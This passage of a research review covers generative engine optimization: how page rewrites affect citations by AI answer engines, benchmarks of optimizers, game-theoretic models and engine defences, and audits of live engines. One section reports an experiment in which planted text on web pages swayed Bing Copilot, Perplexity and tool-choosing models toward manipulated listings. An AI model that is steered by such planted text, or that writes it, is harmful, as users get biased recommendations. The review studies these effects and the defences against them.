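| 9 | +0.04 | −0.36 |

The adopters' gain almost disappears as more providers adopt, but in every row adopting still moves a provider up 0.4 places. Once nine have adopted, the tenth adopts mainly to avoid falling behind. As in the game with five rewrites, a provider can be right to rewrite even though providers as a group gain nothing.

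### Putting the search step back

Most research on GEO still keeps the retrieved pages fixed, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a complete engine built over 171,003 web pages. A keyword search finds 100 passages, a model reranks them, and GPT-5-mini writes an answer from the top ten. For each of 2,700 queries, the researchers picked one page that had reached the top ten, had a model rewrite it without giving it the query, and ran the search again.

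The table shows the results of rewriting only the body text. AutoGEO, a learned optimizer described below, lost the most.

| Share of queries in which the page is | Original | Average of ten methods | AutoGEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the top 20 of the search | 58% | 53% | 37% |
| in the top ten after reranking | 100% | 84% | 58% |
| cited in the answer | 50% | 47% | 39% |

On average, the rewrites reduced presence in the search results by 9%, presence after reranking by 16% and citations by 6%. Some removed the words people search for, such as one that changed "eating" to "alimentary routines" and "sleeping" to "somnolence". AutoGEO made pages much longer, which diluted their keywords.

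These results may also explain why rewriting looks so much more effective in tests with fixed pages. The model can cite a page only if it is in the top ten. It cited the original 50% of the time, but it cited the AutoGEO version in 39 of the 58 cases (67%) where that version reached the top ten. Those pages were probably stronger to begin with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. Still, it is consistent with rewriting making the model less likely to read a page but more likely to cite it once read.

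The test is biased against rewriting in two ways. Every page starts in the top ten, so the test can't measure the benefit of a rewrite that would lift a page from fifteenth to fifth. Keyword search also penalizes changes in vocabulary. When Kim and colleagues used a search that compares meanings instead, AutoGEO reduced presence in the top 20 by 2% rather than 36%. Rewriting still reduced citations, by 12% on average, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers.

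Rewriting the title, page description, headings and machine-readable labels worked better than rewriting the body. It raised presence in the top 20 by 22% and citations by 2%. For example, "Panel Clarifies Advice" became "IOM Panel Clarifies Vitamin D Guidance", which is also a better title for people. Kim and colleagues then designed a method that puts key names and numbers in these fields, states the main claim first and stays on topic. The method raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%.

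Keywords alone didn't get pages cited. In a comparison of three rewriting models, a Llama model produced short pages full of keywords. Its rewrites ranked highest in the initial search for 42.2% of pages but did best in the final answer for only 7.0%. Many of them mentioned the query's terms without answering the question.

### Optimizers that learn what an engine prefers

The nine original rewrites follow fixed rules. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoGEO, which learns its rules from the engine's own answers. For each query, AutoGEO finds the two pages whose shares of the answer differ most, and a language model explains the difference. AutoGEO then merges thousands of these explanations into a short list of rules, such as covering the topic comprehensively, and a language model rewrites pages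 to follow them.

AutoGEO raised a page's share from 19.4 to 34.9, an 80% increase, on queries from the first GEO study, with five fixed pages per query and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writing the answers. The increase was 29% with GPT-4o-mini and 15% with Claude 3 Haiku. On a set of research questions, the share with Gemini rose from 20.2 to 43.8, and pages that started with the lowest shares rose from 9.5 to 35.8. The rules for different models overlapped much more than the rules for shopping queries and general questions did, so a provider may need to adapt more to its subject than to the engine.

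Wu, Zhong and colleagues describe AutoGEO as cooperative because answer quality stayed about the same on most of their measures. One exception was faithfulness to sources, which dropped from 97% to 85% when Claude 3 Haiku answered the research questions.

In *AgenticGEO*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that no single set of rules suits every page. Their system keeps an archive of rewriting instructions and creates new ones by altering those that work. A small model predicts which instruction will help a given page, and the system applies up to three in turn. It raised the average share by 26% when a Qwen model wrote the answers and by 28% when a Llama model did. AutoGEO raised it by 17% and 19% in the same tests. But AgenticGEO's rewriting model is given the user's question, which a provider would have to guess.

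Yuan and colleagues also found that AutoGEO's rewrites drifted further from the original text than their own. They measured drift by comparing the meaning of the wording, not by checking facts, so changing a battery life from six hours to ten would barely affect the result.

E-GEO, a benchmark for online shopping, shows a similar split between fixed and learned methods. According to Martinez, ten of its fifteen hand-written recipes had no effect or a negative effect, while systematically optimized instructions did better.

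| Study | Pages the model sees | What counts as a gain | Models that write the answers | Effect of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | five, fixed | share of the answer | GPT-3.5-turbo | up to +41% |
| Puerto and colleagues | about five to ten, fixed | earlier citation | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | at most 0.36 places, if significant |
| Wu, Zhong and colleagues | five, fixed | share of the answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku | +15% to +80% on the original queries |
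| Yuan and colleagues | fixed | share of the answer | Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.3-70B | +26% and +28% on the original queries |
| Kim and colleagues | top ten of a new search | being cited | GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6% and −12% on average, body text only |

The large gains all come from studies that fix the pages and count words. Nobody seems to have run AgenticGEO through a full search.

The methods also differ in how much they may change a page. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Last Choice*, point out that a benchmark can compare a method that only appends a short text with one that rewrites the whole page. A higher score may then reflect looser limits rather than a better optimizer. They propose that each benchmark specify which parts of a page a method may change, how it may change them, and what it must preserve. These limits matter a lot for gaming, because a method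 that is free to add claims can raise its score by inventing them.

### One feature at a time

An optimizer changes many things at once, so its gain doesn't show which change mattered. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave models two versions of a product review that differed in one feature and recorded which version the model cited first. They tested 18 features on six models, including GPT-5.2, in 252,000 trials. They replaced real brands with invented ones and swapped the order of the two versions, except when order was the feature under test. About 86% of answers cited only one page, so a version that wasn't cited first usually wasn't cited at all.

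The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 3 means that the version with the feature has 3 to 1 odds of being cited first, which is a probability of 75%.

| Feature | GPT-5.2 | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic of the question | over 10,000 | 221 to over 10,000 |
| Listed first | over 10,000 | 1,795 to over 10,000 |
| Dated 2026 instead of 2019 | over 10,000 | 14 to over 10,000 |
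| Gives technical specifications | 243 | 9 to over 10,000 |
| Gives a price | 30 | 6 to over 10,000 |
| Confident instead of hedged | 4.8 | 2.7 to 754 |
| Supports its claims with evidence | 2.1 | 2.1 to over 10,000 |
| Organized sections instead of dense text | 1.3 | 0.8 to 1.7 |

Vishwakarma and colleagues call topic, position, date and price "gatekeepers" and say that failing on any one of them can rule out a citation, however strong the page is otherwise. The experiment doesn't establish this, because each trial compares two otherwise equal pages, so even a slight preference can decide nearly every contest. No trial tests whether a page with a price but no specifications beats one with specifications but no price. Vishwakarma and colleagues also say that all four gatekeepers have odds ratios above 100, but the estimates for price are between 6 and 36 in four of the six models.

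Hiding the brands removed a confounding factor but made the comparison less realistic. Chen and Koudas found in controlled experiments that brand names affect the model's choices, which could put a small headphone maker at a disadvantage even if its page is complete and up to date.

### A newer model and real searches

In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 run its own searches to answer 129 everyday questions, and saved everything it read. They then picked 113 pairs of pages that had appeared in the same search results and supported the same fact. For each pair, they changed the layout of one page or swapped the order of the two pages, and had the model write the final answer again.

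A page received 0.50 more citations per answer when it used headings and lists instead of continuous prose, up from an average of 2.69. The total number of citations didn't increase. The chance that the model cited the page at all rose by 4.5 percentage points, but the uncertainty interval runs from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 10.4. So layout can increase citations to a page the model already cites, but it isn't clear that it leads the model to cite a page it would otherwise ignore.

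The effect of position was much smaller than in the earlier experiments. The model cited 85.1% of the pages that were in first place when it first saw them, and 42.8% of those in fifth. But moving a page above its rival raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points in the main test, and did not raise it in a second test with 56 pairs. The top pages therefore seem to be cited more mostly because they are better or more relevant. Selvam and Ghosh asked for thorough citations, and a typical answer contained 29 citations to six different pages. Order probably matters far more when a model cites only one of two pages.

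When some runs were repeated without any changes, the model reversed its decision on whether to cite a page in 15% of cases. A provider who checks one answer before a rewrite and one after it can therefore easily mistake chance for success.

GPT-5.4 is the newest OpenAI model in these experiments, and none includes the flagship models of late 2026. The evidence on fixed recipes and learned optimizers comes mostly from even older models. The main exception is Kim and colleagues' engine, which uses GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

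### The return to gaming and to better pages

These measurements can replace the assumed payoff in the game with five pages. Adding quotations in the first study was equivalent to multiplying a page's weight by about 1.6. AutoGEO's 80% gain corresponds to a factor of 2.2 and AgenticGEO's 26% gain to 1.35. With a rewriting cost of 5 points, as in the original game, every provider still benefits from rewriting at a factor of 1.6, whatever the others do. At 1.35, the first provider to rewrite gains slightly more than the cost, but each of the others would then gain less than the cost. If a rewrite makes a page lose its place in the search results, as many did in Kim and colleagues' engine, the provider is better off not rewriting, even at zero cost.

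Generic polish therefore seems not worth the effort, at least for a page that the engine already finds. These studies don't show that gathering new information would help more, because no provider did so. In all of them, researchers or language models changed how a page presents its information. Vishwakarma and colleagues' test of prices, specifications and evidence comes closest to substantive improvement.

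The incentives to publish prices and specifications look good. The headphone maker already knows what its earbuds cost and weigh, so it can publish these facts with little effort. Doing so helps buyers and makes a citation more likely.

Evidence is a harder case because the products in that experiment had invented names, so the models could hardly have looked up whether a test had taken place. They rewarded pages that appeared to have evidence, and, as noted earlier, invented figures look just like tested ones. Putting a new date on an old review is an even easier trick.

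Adding statistics, the rewrite most like inventing a battery figure, raised a page's share in the first study, but in Puerto and colleagues' benchmark it lowered pages by 0.53 places for web questions and 0.80 for debates. These results give no evidence that models penalize false statistics in particular.

Candour may even make a page less likely to be cited. In the two-page experiment, all six models tended to cite confident text over hedged text when the facts were the same. The hedging was clumsy, with phrases like "might possibly deliver", and an honest sentence about whom a product doesn't suit might do better. But a maker that reads these results would have a reason to delete its caveats.

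## Experiments in which providers and engines adapt to each other

In the experiments described so far, researchers rewrote one page and kept the engine and the competing pages fixed. On the web, if a headphone maker gains from a rewrite, its rivals soon copy it, and the engine may start treating such pages differently. A smaller group of experiments allows for some of these responses. Most of these experiments use language models as the providers, so they are better evidence about incentives than about how real firms behave.

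### A measured prisoner's dilemma

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) measured what happens when several sellers manipulate the same deployed engine. They put up 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news stories, then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations based on them. Some pages contained text meant to sway the language model, and the others were ordinary listings.

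When two comparable invented cameras both had ordinary pages, Copilot always recommended both. When one seller manipulated its page, Copilot recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Copilot had already recommended the manipulated camera every time, so the gap arose because it recommended the rival less often. In another test, the invented cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without manipulation and 59.4% with it, compared with 57.9% for the real ones.

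The researchers then used four competing listings and varied how many were manipulated. A seller with an ordinary page got more recommendations by manipulating it, however many rivals had already done so. But as more sellers manipulated their pages, all of them ended up with fewer recommendations than if nobody had. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Hu assumes in the repeated game.

It is also harsher than the five-page game in the first section, where the providers always had 100 points of credit to divide and lost only the cost of rewriting. Here the total shrank because Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several manipulated pages, which left the user without a recommendation as well.

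The pattern recurred with other models and with real products among the competitors, though its severity varied. It also appeared when Claude and GPT-4 chose among tools for fetching news. Manipulating one tool could make it up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as a comparable one. When several tools were manipulated, Claude went back to a neutral one or used none.

These results are for the engines of early 2024, and Microsoft said it was adding protections after the researchers reported the problem. Most of the queries also named the researchers' own website, so the pages didn't have to compete for a place in the search results. Getting a place may be easier than it sounds, because in half of a sample of ordinary searches Copilot read at least one page that ranked below tenth in Bing's index. Martinez accepts the experiments as evidence that manipulators interfere with one another, but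 not as evidence of an equilibrium on the ordinary web. The researchers chose how many pages to manipulate, and no seller adapted over time.

### When rivals rewrite ordinary pages

Martinez recommends testing each rewriting method at several adoption rates and measuring the effect on pages that don't adopt it. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Beyond the Vacuum*, with five pages for each of 1,000 queries. They rewrote zero to four of a page's rivals by adding quotations, applying AutoGEO or using a random mix of techniques. The table gives the page's share of the answer written by gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model.

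| Version of the page | No rival rewrites | Average over five adoption rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| With added quotations | 22.0 | 19.6 |
| With added statistics | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| AutoGEO | 27.2 | 24.8 |
| Method that reads the rival pages | 32.6 | 29.9 |

Every version lost some of its share as rivals rewrote their pages, but the advantage over an unchanged page changed little. It fell from 12.6 points to 11.9 for the best method and from 7.1 to 6.8 for AutoGEO, and rose from 3.1 to 3.7 for added statistics. A provider therefore still has a reason to rewrite after its rivals have, if the rewrite is cheap, as the earlier discussion of C-SEO Bench's adoption curve suggested. When a Llama model wrote the answers, the best method's advantage shrank more, from 9.4 points to 6.7, but was still large.

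When four rivals also rewrote their pages, a page that used any single technique got less than 20.0, which is what an unchanged page gets when nobody rewrites. So providers using these simple techniques face much the same dilemma as the camera sellers, even though they don't attack the engine.

The best method uses a small language model that reads all five pages and chooses a combination from 15 techniques. It improved visibility, but its pages received the lowest faithfulness score of any method scored. A language model that compared rewritten pages with the originals gave them 4.90, against 8.29 for unchanged pages. Sourirajan and colleagues reply that the score measures distance from the original text, so it can't distinguish invented material from true additions. They had told the rewriting model not to invent quotations, sources or numbers, but they didn't check how often it complied,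 so this method's pages need checking more than those of the other methods.

### Repeated competitions among authors

A research group at the Technion in Israel has run ranking competitions over many rounds. Several authors start with the same short document and try to rank first for a query. After each round, they see the ranking and everyone's text, but not how the ranker works, and then revise their own documents.

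The first contests were between students, who tended to imitate whichever document had just won, as Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *CSP*. Imitation is sensible when past rankings are the only clue to how the ranker scores documents, but it makes the documents more alike and can reduce the amount of relevant content available. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports the same imitation in contests between people and language models, and between models alone. In *Competitive Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2024) proved that when authors compete for several queries at once, an equilibrium may not exist.

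Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues replaced the students with language models and ran contests of 30 rounds. The models' documents became more alike than the students' had, even though the researchers had tried to discourage copying. The choice of model also affected the contests more than the choice of ranker. Part of the similarity probably comes from the design, because all the competitors in a contest were copies of one model given different personas, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. However, many providers on the web also use the same few models.

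The authors in these contests relied only on their instructions and the past rankings. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained authors to win. They simulated contests, collected the top-ranked and bottom-ranked documents from each round, and trained a model to write documents more like the top-ranked ones than the bottom-ranked ones. Their best author, a small Mistral model, won 60% of rounds against untrained authors based on other models, compared with 20% expected by chance. It won 75% against untrained copies of its own model.

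A version of the same author that had learned what ranks well, but had never trained on contests, won only 29% of rounds against the mixed field. Most of the benefit of training therefore came from learning to compete with authors who respond. A provider that hires a consultant to find out what ranks well on an engine may be learning the less valuable part of the skill.

The trained author's lead was largest at the start. By round 30 its rivals had improved, and all the authors had converged on similar, highly relevant documents. In most rounds the trained author also stayed closer to its original text than the untrained author did, so winning didn't require more distortion in this setting. When the researchers changed the ranker after training, trained authors still won between 27% and 58% of rounds. So an engine that changes its ranking method would remove some of a skilled provider's advantage,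 but probably not all of it.

The documents in these contests were about 150 words long, and the rankers scored them mostly on how close they were in meaning to the query. The contests included no written answers, and providers did not compete for citations. The documents were real text, whereas *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* represents content as points in space, but whether the text was true did not affect the results. In *Content Promotion as a Strategic Game*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues say that designing authors for chat-style engines will require a new simulator, partly because it isn't clear what a provider should count as success.

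### An engine that learns from rewrites

The engine's method stays fixed within each of these experiments. Xu and colleagues let both sides adapt, in the repeated Stackelberg game that the first section introduced. A round goes as follows:

1. The provider compares pages that the engine cites a lot with pages that it cites less, works out rules for getting cited, and rewrites its page to follow them.
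2. The engine compares the old and new versions of the page and lists the changes that look designed to win citations.
3. The engine applies its defence and writes the answer. The provider sees what happened and rewrites again.

The engine sees the rewritten page but not the provider's rules, a situation game theorists call partial monitoring. It has to infer the rules, which is hard because much of what providers do to win citations is also good writing. Xu and colleagues therefore have a language model delete generic advice, such as "be relevant", from the engine's list of suspicious patterns. In a test on high-quality pages, the match between this list and the provider's actual rules (1 is perfect) rose from 0.86 to 0.93 over five rounds with this step and fell from 0.95 to 0.87 without it.

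### How hard the engine should push back

In the model, the engine chooses the strength α of its penalty on manipulation. It wants to minimize

L(α) = g(α) + μ·α·β·ρ·σ_q·σ_m + ½·γ·α²

The first term, g(α), is the visibility of the rewritten pages. The second is the harm from penalizing good pages by mistake. It grows with the correlation ρ between quality and manipulation, their spreads σ_q and σ_m, the weight β that the engine gives to quality, and the weight μ that it gives to such mistakes. The last term covers any other drawback of a heavy defence.

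For a small penalty, g(α) is close to g(0) − B·α + ½·Q·α², where B is how quickly the rewritten pages lose visibility as the engine begins to penalize them, and Q is how much that effect changes as the penalty grows. Setting the slope of L to zero gives the best penalty:

α* = max(0, (B − μ·β·ρ·σ_q·σ_m) / (Q + γ))

Suppose B is 0.12, μ·β·σ_q·σ_m is 0.2 and Q + γ is 0.4. If manipulation is uncorrelated with quality, the best penalty is 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.3. The best penalty falls to 0.15 when the correlation is 0.3, and is zero when the correlation is 0.6 or higher.

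Even a well-chosen penalty may not do much. In each round, the visibility it removes is roughly

c·(1 − e)·s·α

where s is how much manipulation the pages contain, e is the engine's error in inferring the providers' rules, and c is a constant. Providers can increase e by changing their tricks. In the simulations, a defence that warned the model about suspicious pages had lost much of its effect by the second round. If the engine then relaxes the penalty, the game can reach the stalemate described earlier.

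### Paying for facts that the engine can check

A penalty tells the headphone maker what to avoid, but gives it no reason to improve the page. Xu and colleagues add a reward for what they call verifiable content. The score that determines a page's chance of citation becomes

v = β·q − α·m + λ·n + b

Here n measures the facts that the rewrite makes easier to find and that the earlier version of the page supports, and λ is the strength of the reward. A language model reads both versions and counts these facts and any unsupported claims. The engine caps the reward, subtracts a penalty for suspicious changes, and moves the page up or down the list before the answering model reads it.

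In the earbuds example from the first section, a rewrite earns credit for bringing the three supported facts (battery life, sweat resistance and weight) to the top, but none for the two invented endorsements.

Suppose there are five equally good pages and each supported fact is worth 0.2. Without a penalty, the two invented endorsements would raise the page's score by 0.4, but the engine subtracts 0.6 for them.

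| The maker's page | Change in score | Chance of citation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 20% |
| Endorsements, no defence | +0.4 | 27% |
| Endorsements, penalty only | −0.2 | 17% |
| Endorsements and three facts, penalty and reward | +0.4 | 27% |
| Three facts, penalty and reward | +0.6 | 31% |

With the penalty alone, the maker does best to leave the page as it is. With the reward, it does best to present its facts clearly and leave out the endorsements. If all five providers do this, each goes back to a 20% chance, but the engine has five clearer pages to work from. But the fourth row shows that a page with enough supported facts can include a few invented endorsements and still do better than the original.

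Xu and colleagues also prove that a small reward helps users with little effect on providers' payoffs. Suppose a provider earns a reward of λ per unit of checkable content, and bringing out an amount x lowers its payoff by ½·h·x². The provider chooses x = λ/h, for a net gain of λ²/(2h). With h = 2 and λ = 0.1, x is 0.05 and the net gain is 0.0025, so the reward changes what the provider writes twenty times as much as it changes the provider's payoff.

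The proof explains why providers would respond, but the benefit to users is mostly assumed. It takes for granted that bringing out facts helps users and has no side effects on manipulation or quality. It also holds only for small rewards and penalties. Xu and colleagues say they haven't established an equilibrium for unrestricted rewriting, but they report a longer simulation in which visibility stayed roughly constant from round five to round eight.

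### Five rounds on three engines

The main simulations ran for five rounds on shopping queries, research questions and queries from the first GEO study, with up to 1,000 queries in each set and five pages per query. AutoGEO rewrote pages, and the answering model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5.

Xu and colleagues compared the reward with three other defences. One labels suspicious pages, moves them down the list and warns the model. Another removes suspicious pages, and the third looks for 24 promotional phrases and filters them out. The results for shopping queries with Gemini were:

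| Defence | Visibility removed by the defence | Visibility compared with no rewriting | Sum | Answer quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2.7% | −2.0% | 0.7 | 0.506 |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% | −0.6 | 0.515 |
| Filtering phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% | −1.0 | 0.515 |
| Reward for verifiable content | 14.4% | +2.2% | 16.6 | 0.520 |

The first column represents the interests of the engine and its users, and the second represents those of providers. Removing suspicious pages halved the rewritten pages' visibility, but providers lost almost exactly the same amount compared with never having rewritten. The reward had the highest sum of the two columns in all nine combinations of engine and query set, ranging from 3.3 to 25.6. On average it beat the best of the other defences by 12.1 points. Providers' visibility stayed within 5 points of its original level throughout,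 which is about as much as it varies between repeated runs.

Xu and colleagues then removed one part of the mechanism at a time. The sum turned negative without the suspicion penalty and stayed near zero without the reward. It also stayed near zero when the engine told the answering model about the checks but didn't reorder the pages, so the benefit depends on reordering. In another test, they told the provider exactly how the reward worked and let it optimize against the rule. The sum fell but remained far above its level with the warning, apparently because the best way to exploit the rule is to bring out more checkable facts.

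One example compares the video games ARK and Roblox. Under the warning, a fifth-round rewrite included the claim "over 100 unique dinosaurs", which the original page didn't support. The rewrites of this page contained four to six unsupported claims under the warning and one under the reward.

### What the sum measures

The sum is a poor measure of success because, whenever rewriting raises visibility, having no defence scores higher than any defence that reduces the visibility of the rewritten pages. Suppose a page has a visibility of 20 before rewriting and 24 after it, and a defence brings it down to 21. The defence has removed 12.5% of the page's visibility, leaving it 5% above where it started, for a sum of 17.5. With no defence, the reduction is 0% and the page stays 20% above where it started, for a sum of 20.

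Now suppose the rewrite doesn't help, so that the page stays at 20, and the defence cuts it to 10. The sum is 50 − 50 = 0. It would be zero for any other cut too. In general, if visibility is g₀ before rewriting, gₐ after it and g_d after the defence, the sum is

(g_d / g₀) × (1 − g₀ / gₐ)

and this can be large only if rewriting works.

The published percentages measure how much rewriting changed visibility in each case before the defence took effect. For shopping queries with Gemini, rewriting raised visibility by about 19% under the reward and 1% under the warning, and lowered it by 1% when the engine removed suspicious pages. Across all nine combinations, the change ranged from 3% to 36% under the reward and from −4% to 4% under the other defences. The one-for-one trade-off from removing pages is therefore largely arithmetic. A negative sum also means that rewriting lowered visibility,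 which makes it hard to accept the researchers' explanation that providers were farming the reward when there was no penalty.

The mechanism may still work. Rewriting may have been more effective under the reward because providers were presenting real facts, as Xu and colleagues intended. But successful gaming could produce the same sum, so the case for the mechanism depends on direct measures of quality.

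The scores favour the reward by small margins. A language model gave the rewritten shopping pages an average quality score of 0.760 under the reward and between 0.724 and 0.741 under the other defences. The pages' factuality score was 0.820 under the reward and 0.778 under the warning. The answers users see improved much less. They averaged 0.520 under the reward, 0.506 under the warning and 0.515 under the other two defences. In a separate test where the engine searched several times before answering, a broader quality score was 0.600 with the reward, 0.578 with the warning and 0.584 with no defence.

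Xu and colleagues answer some of these worries. They present the direct quality scores as an independent check on the visibility figures, and three judge models rated the rewrites made under the reward higher. They also varied the weights in the sum. Removing suspicious pages comes out ahead on shopping queries only when the first column counts about one and a half times as much as the second. They consider that weighting short-sighted because providers would lose half their exposure. But changing the weights doesn't fix the problem with the equally weighted sum.

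All three answering models were small and cheap, and the results depended heavily on which one wrote the answers. The sum was between 20 and 26 with Claude Haiku 4.5 but between 3 and 10 with GPT-4o-mini. None of the experiments in this section used the flagship models of late 2026, which may be harder to manipulate or better at rewriting pages.

### An earlier version is not proof

The reward measures whether a new page is consistent with the old one, not whether it is true. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a false statement in the old version can still earn credit, and that providers might repeat or split supported claims to reach the cap.

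They checked claims against the old version because the obvious alternative, an outside page, was easier to game. When they let a provider create an outside page that backed up its inventions, many of the inventions went undetected. The provider can't change the old version later, but it wrote that version too, so a headphone maker could put an invented battery life in small print today and move it to the headline next month, when the engine would count it as a supported fact.

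The rule also disadvantages honest new work. If the maker tests its earbuds on runners and adds the results, the checker counts them as unsupported claims because the old page doesn't contain them. The maker would do better to use the same strategy as the liar, first publishing the results quietly and then promoting them in a later version. A newly published page has no earlier version, so it can't earn the reward. Xu and colleagues reply that much of the web is eligible, citing older research in which about 40% of pages changed within a week and about 8% were new.

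The mechanism therefore encourages providers to present the facts they already have, but gives them no direct reason to find new ones. Peer scoring wouldn't help, because it gives no credit for a first-hand result that no other page mentions. To tell the maker's new test from an invented one, an engine would need something like trusted outside checkers, which Xu and colleagues leave to future work.

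## Audits of deployed answer engines

Most of the models assume that an engine scores pages by a stable rule and that providers can see the results. Researchers have checked these assumptions by asking live engines thousands of questions and recording which pages they cite. These audits seldom show why a provider wrote a page.

### Cited sources and search results

Answer engines often cite pages that don't rank highly in ordinary search, so search engine optimization alone may not be enough for providers. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran 4,706 queries through Google's ordinary search and five answer engines. Of the domains that AI Overviews cited, 53% weren't in Google's top ten and 27% weren't in its top 100. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between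 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. They found that 52% of the cited domains weren't in the top ten and about 30% appeared nowhere on the first page, which held around 32 links.

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared Google Search, AI Overviews and a Gemini model on 11,500 queries in December 2025. AI Overviews appeared for 51.5% of a representative sample of real searches, but for only 17.4% of shopping keywords. The researchers measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. Similarity averaged 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini, although Google makes both. For lists of nine or ten pages, 0.11 means about two pages in common. For shopping keywords, similarity was at most 0.08 for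 every pair.

Google's and Bing's ordinary search results overlapped even less than Google's did with either AI product, but Bing was small enough for most providers to ignore. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) reports similarly low overlap with Google for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity. It used 1,000 questions close to the headphone maker's, such as which smartphones are most reliable. The maker therefore competes on several engines at once, and a page tuned for one may gain nothing on another.

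Small providers may do better in AI answers than in ordinary search. In Grossman and colleagues' data, the first ordinary search result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in an AI Overview and 32.6% for the first source in Gemini. Citing less popular sites more often also helps owners of throwaway sites.

The evidence on source quality is mixed. In Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's study, the sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the whole first page of search results. But the top three ordinary results, which people look at most, scored slightly higher than the AI Overviews' sources. The scale covers only 60% of the cited pages and leaves out many brands' own sites, so it can't show whether engines pick good product pages.

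Engines also cite a fair amount of text that language models probably wrote. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in which a detector classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. In another audit, which covered subjects where bad advice can do serious harm, AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for search rank.

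*When Content is Goliath and Algorithm is David* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason. In data on about 10,000 websites, AI Overviews favoured text that a language model finds easy to predict, and pages that resembled one another in meaning. Gemini showed the same preferences when the researchers gave it the pages directly, so the preferences probably come from the model rather than from a rule that Google wrote. This fits the assumption in Dekel and colleagues' model that pages get credit for being close to the answer. It also gives providers a reason to have a model reword their pages, whether or not readers benefit. But such rewording needn't make answers worse. When Ma and colleagues had a model polish all the source pages, the answers cited more sites and contained more varied information.

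Websites that withhold content from one Google AI product may be cited less often by another. Sites can use a setting called Google-Extended to keep their content out of Gemini's training and its cited sources. Google says this doesn't affect AI Overviews, but Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely to cite sites that used the setting, after adjusting for popularity and type of site. These sites may differ from others in some other way, so the finding doesn't show that Google penalizes them.

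### How much the citations change

From late January to 20 March 2026, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, tracked how ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity answered 32 Swiss-German prompts on subjects such as running shoes and phone contracts. They then repeated each prompt up to ten times within a day. In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), whose company sells this kind of measurement, put 100 questions to ChatGPT three times on each of 12 occasions over six days in July.

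The table gives the Jaccard similarity between repeated lists of sources. The first two rows combine Grossman and colleagues' immediate repeats with Kirsten and colleagues' later ones.

| Engine | Repeated at once or within a day | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ordinary search | 0.78 | 0.45 after two months |
| AI Overviews | 0.66 | 0.18 after two months |
| Schulte and colleagues' four engines, by subject | 0.32–0.43 | 0.34–0.42 the next day |
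| ChatGPT, cited domains | 0.30 | 0.28 on other days |

In the last two rows, waiting a day makes little difference, so most of the short-term variation is chance. Mehri and colleagues attribute 66% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations to differences between repeats on the same occasion, and less than 4% to differences between days and occasions.

The studies disagree about which engines are most consistent across repeated runs. Schulte and colleagues found an overlap between runs of 0.51 for Gemini and 0.28 for Perplexity, while *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports about 0.30 for Gemini and 0.50 for Perplexity. The choice of questions and settings probably matters as much as the engine.

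Small edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", also change which sources AI Overviews uses. These edits reduced the overlap between sources by 29% compared with repeating the query unchanged. For ordinary search, the reduction was 14%.

Answer engines sometimes reverse their answers when a question is repeated. Kirsten and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions twice, five minutes apart. The answer changed in 17% of cases in one test of AI Overviews, 11% in another, and 27% with Perplexity's model. One AI Overview first stated that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then stated that it does.

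Mehri and colleagues checked a set of AI Overviews eight times in July 2026 and found that about 46% of the domains that appeared in one check were missing from the next. They estimate that only about 4% had really dropped out and that the rest were missing by chance, but this estimate depends on a statistical model they are still reviewing. If the estimate is roughly right, the engine's underlying choice of sources changes much less than its citations do.

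### What instability does to incentives

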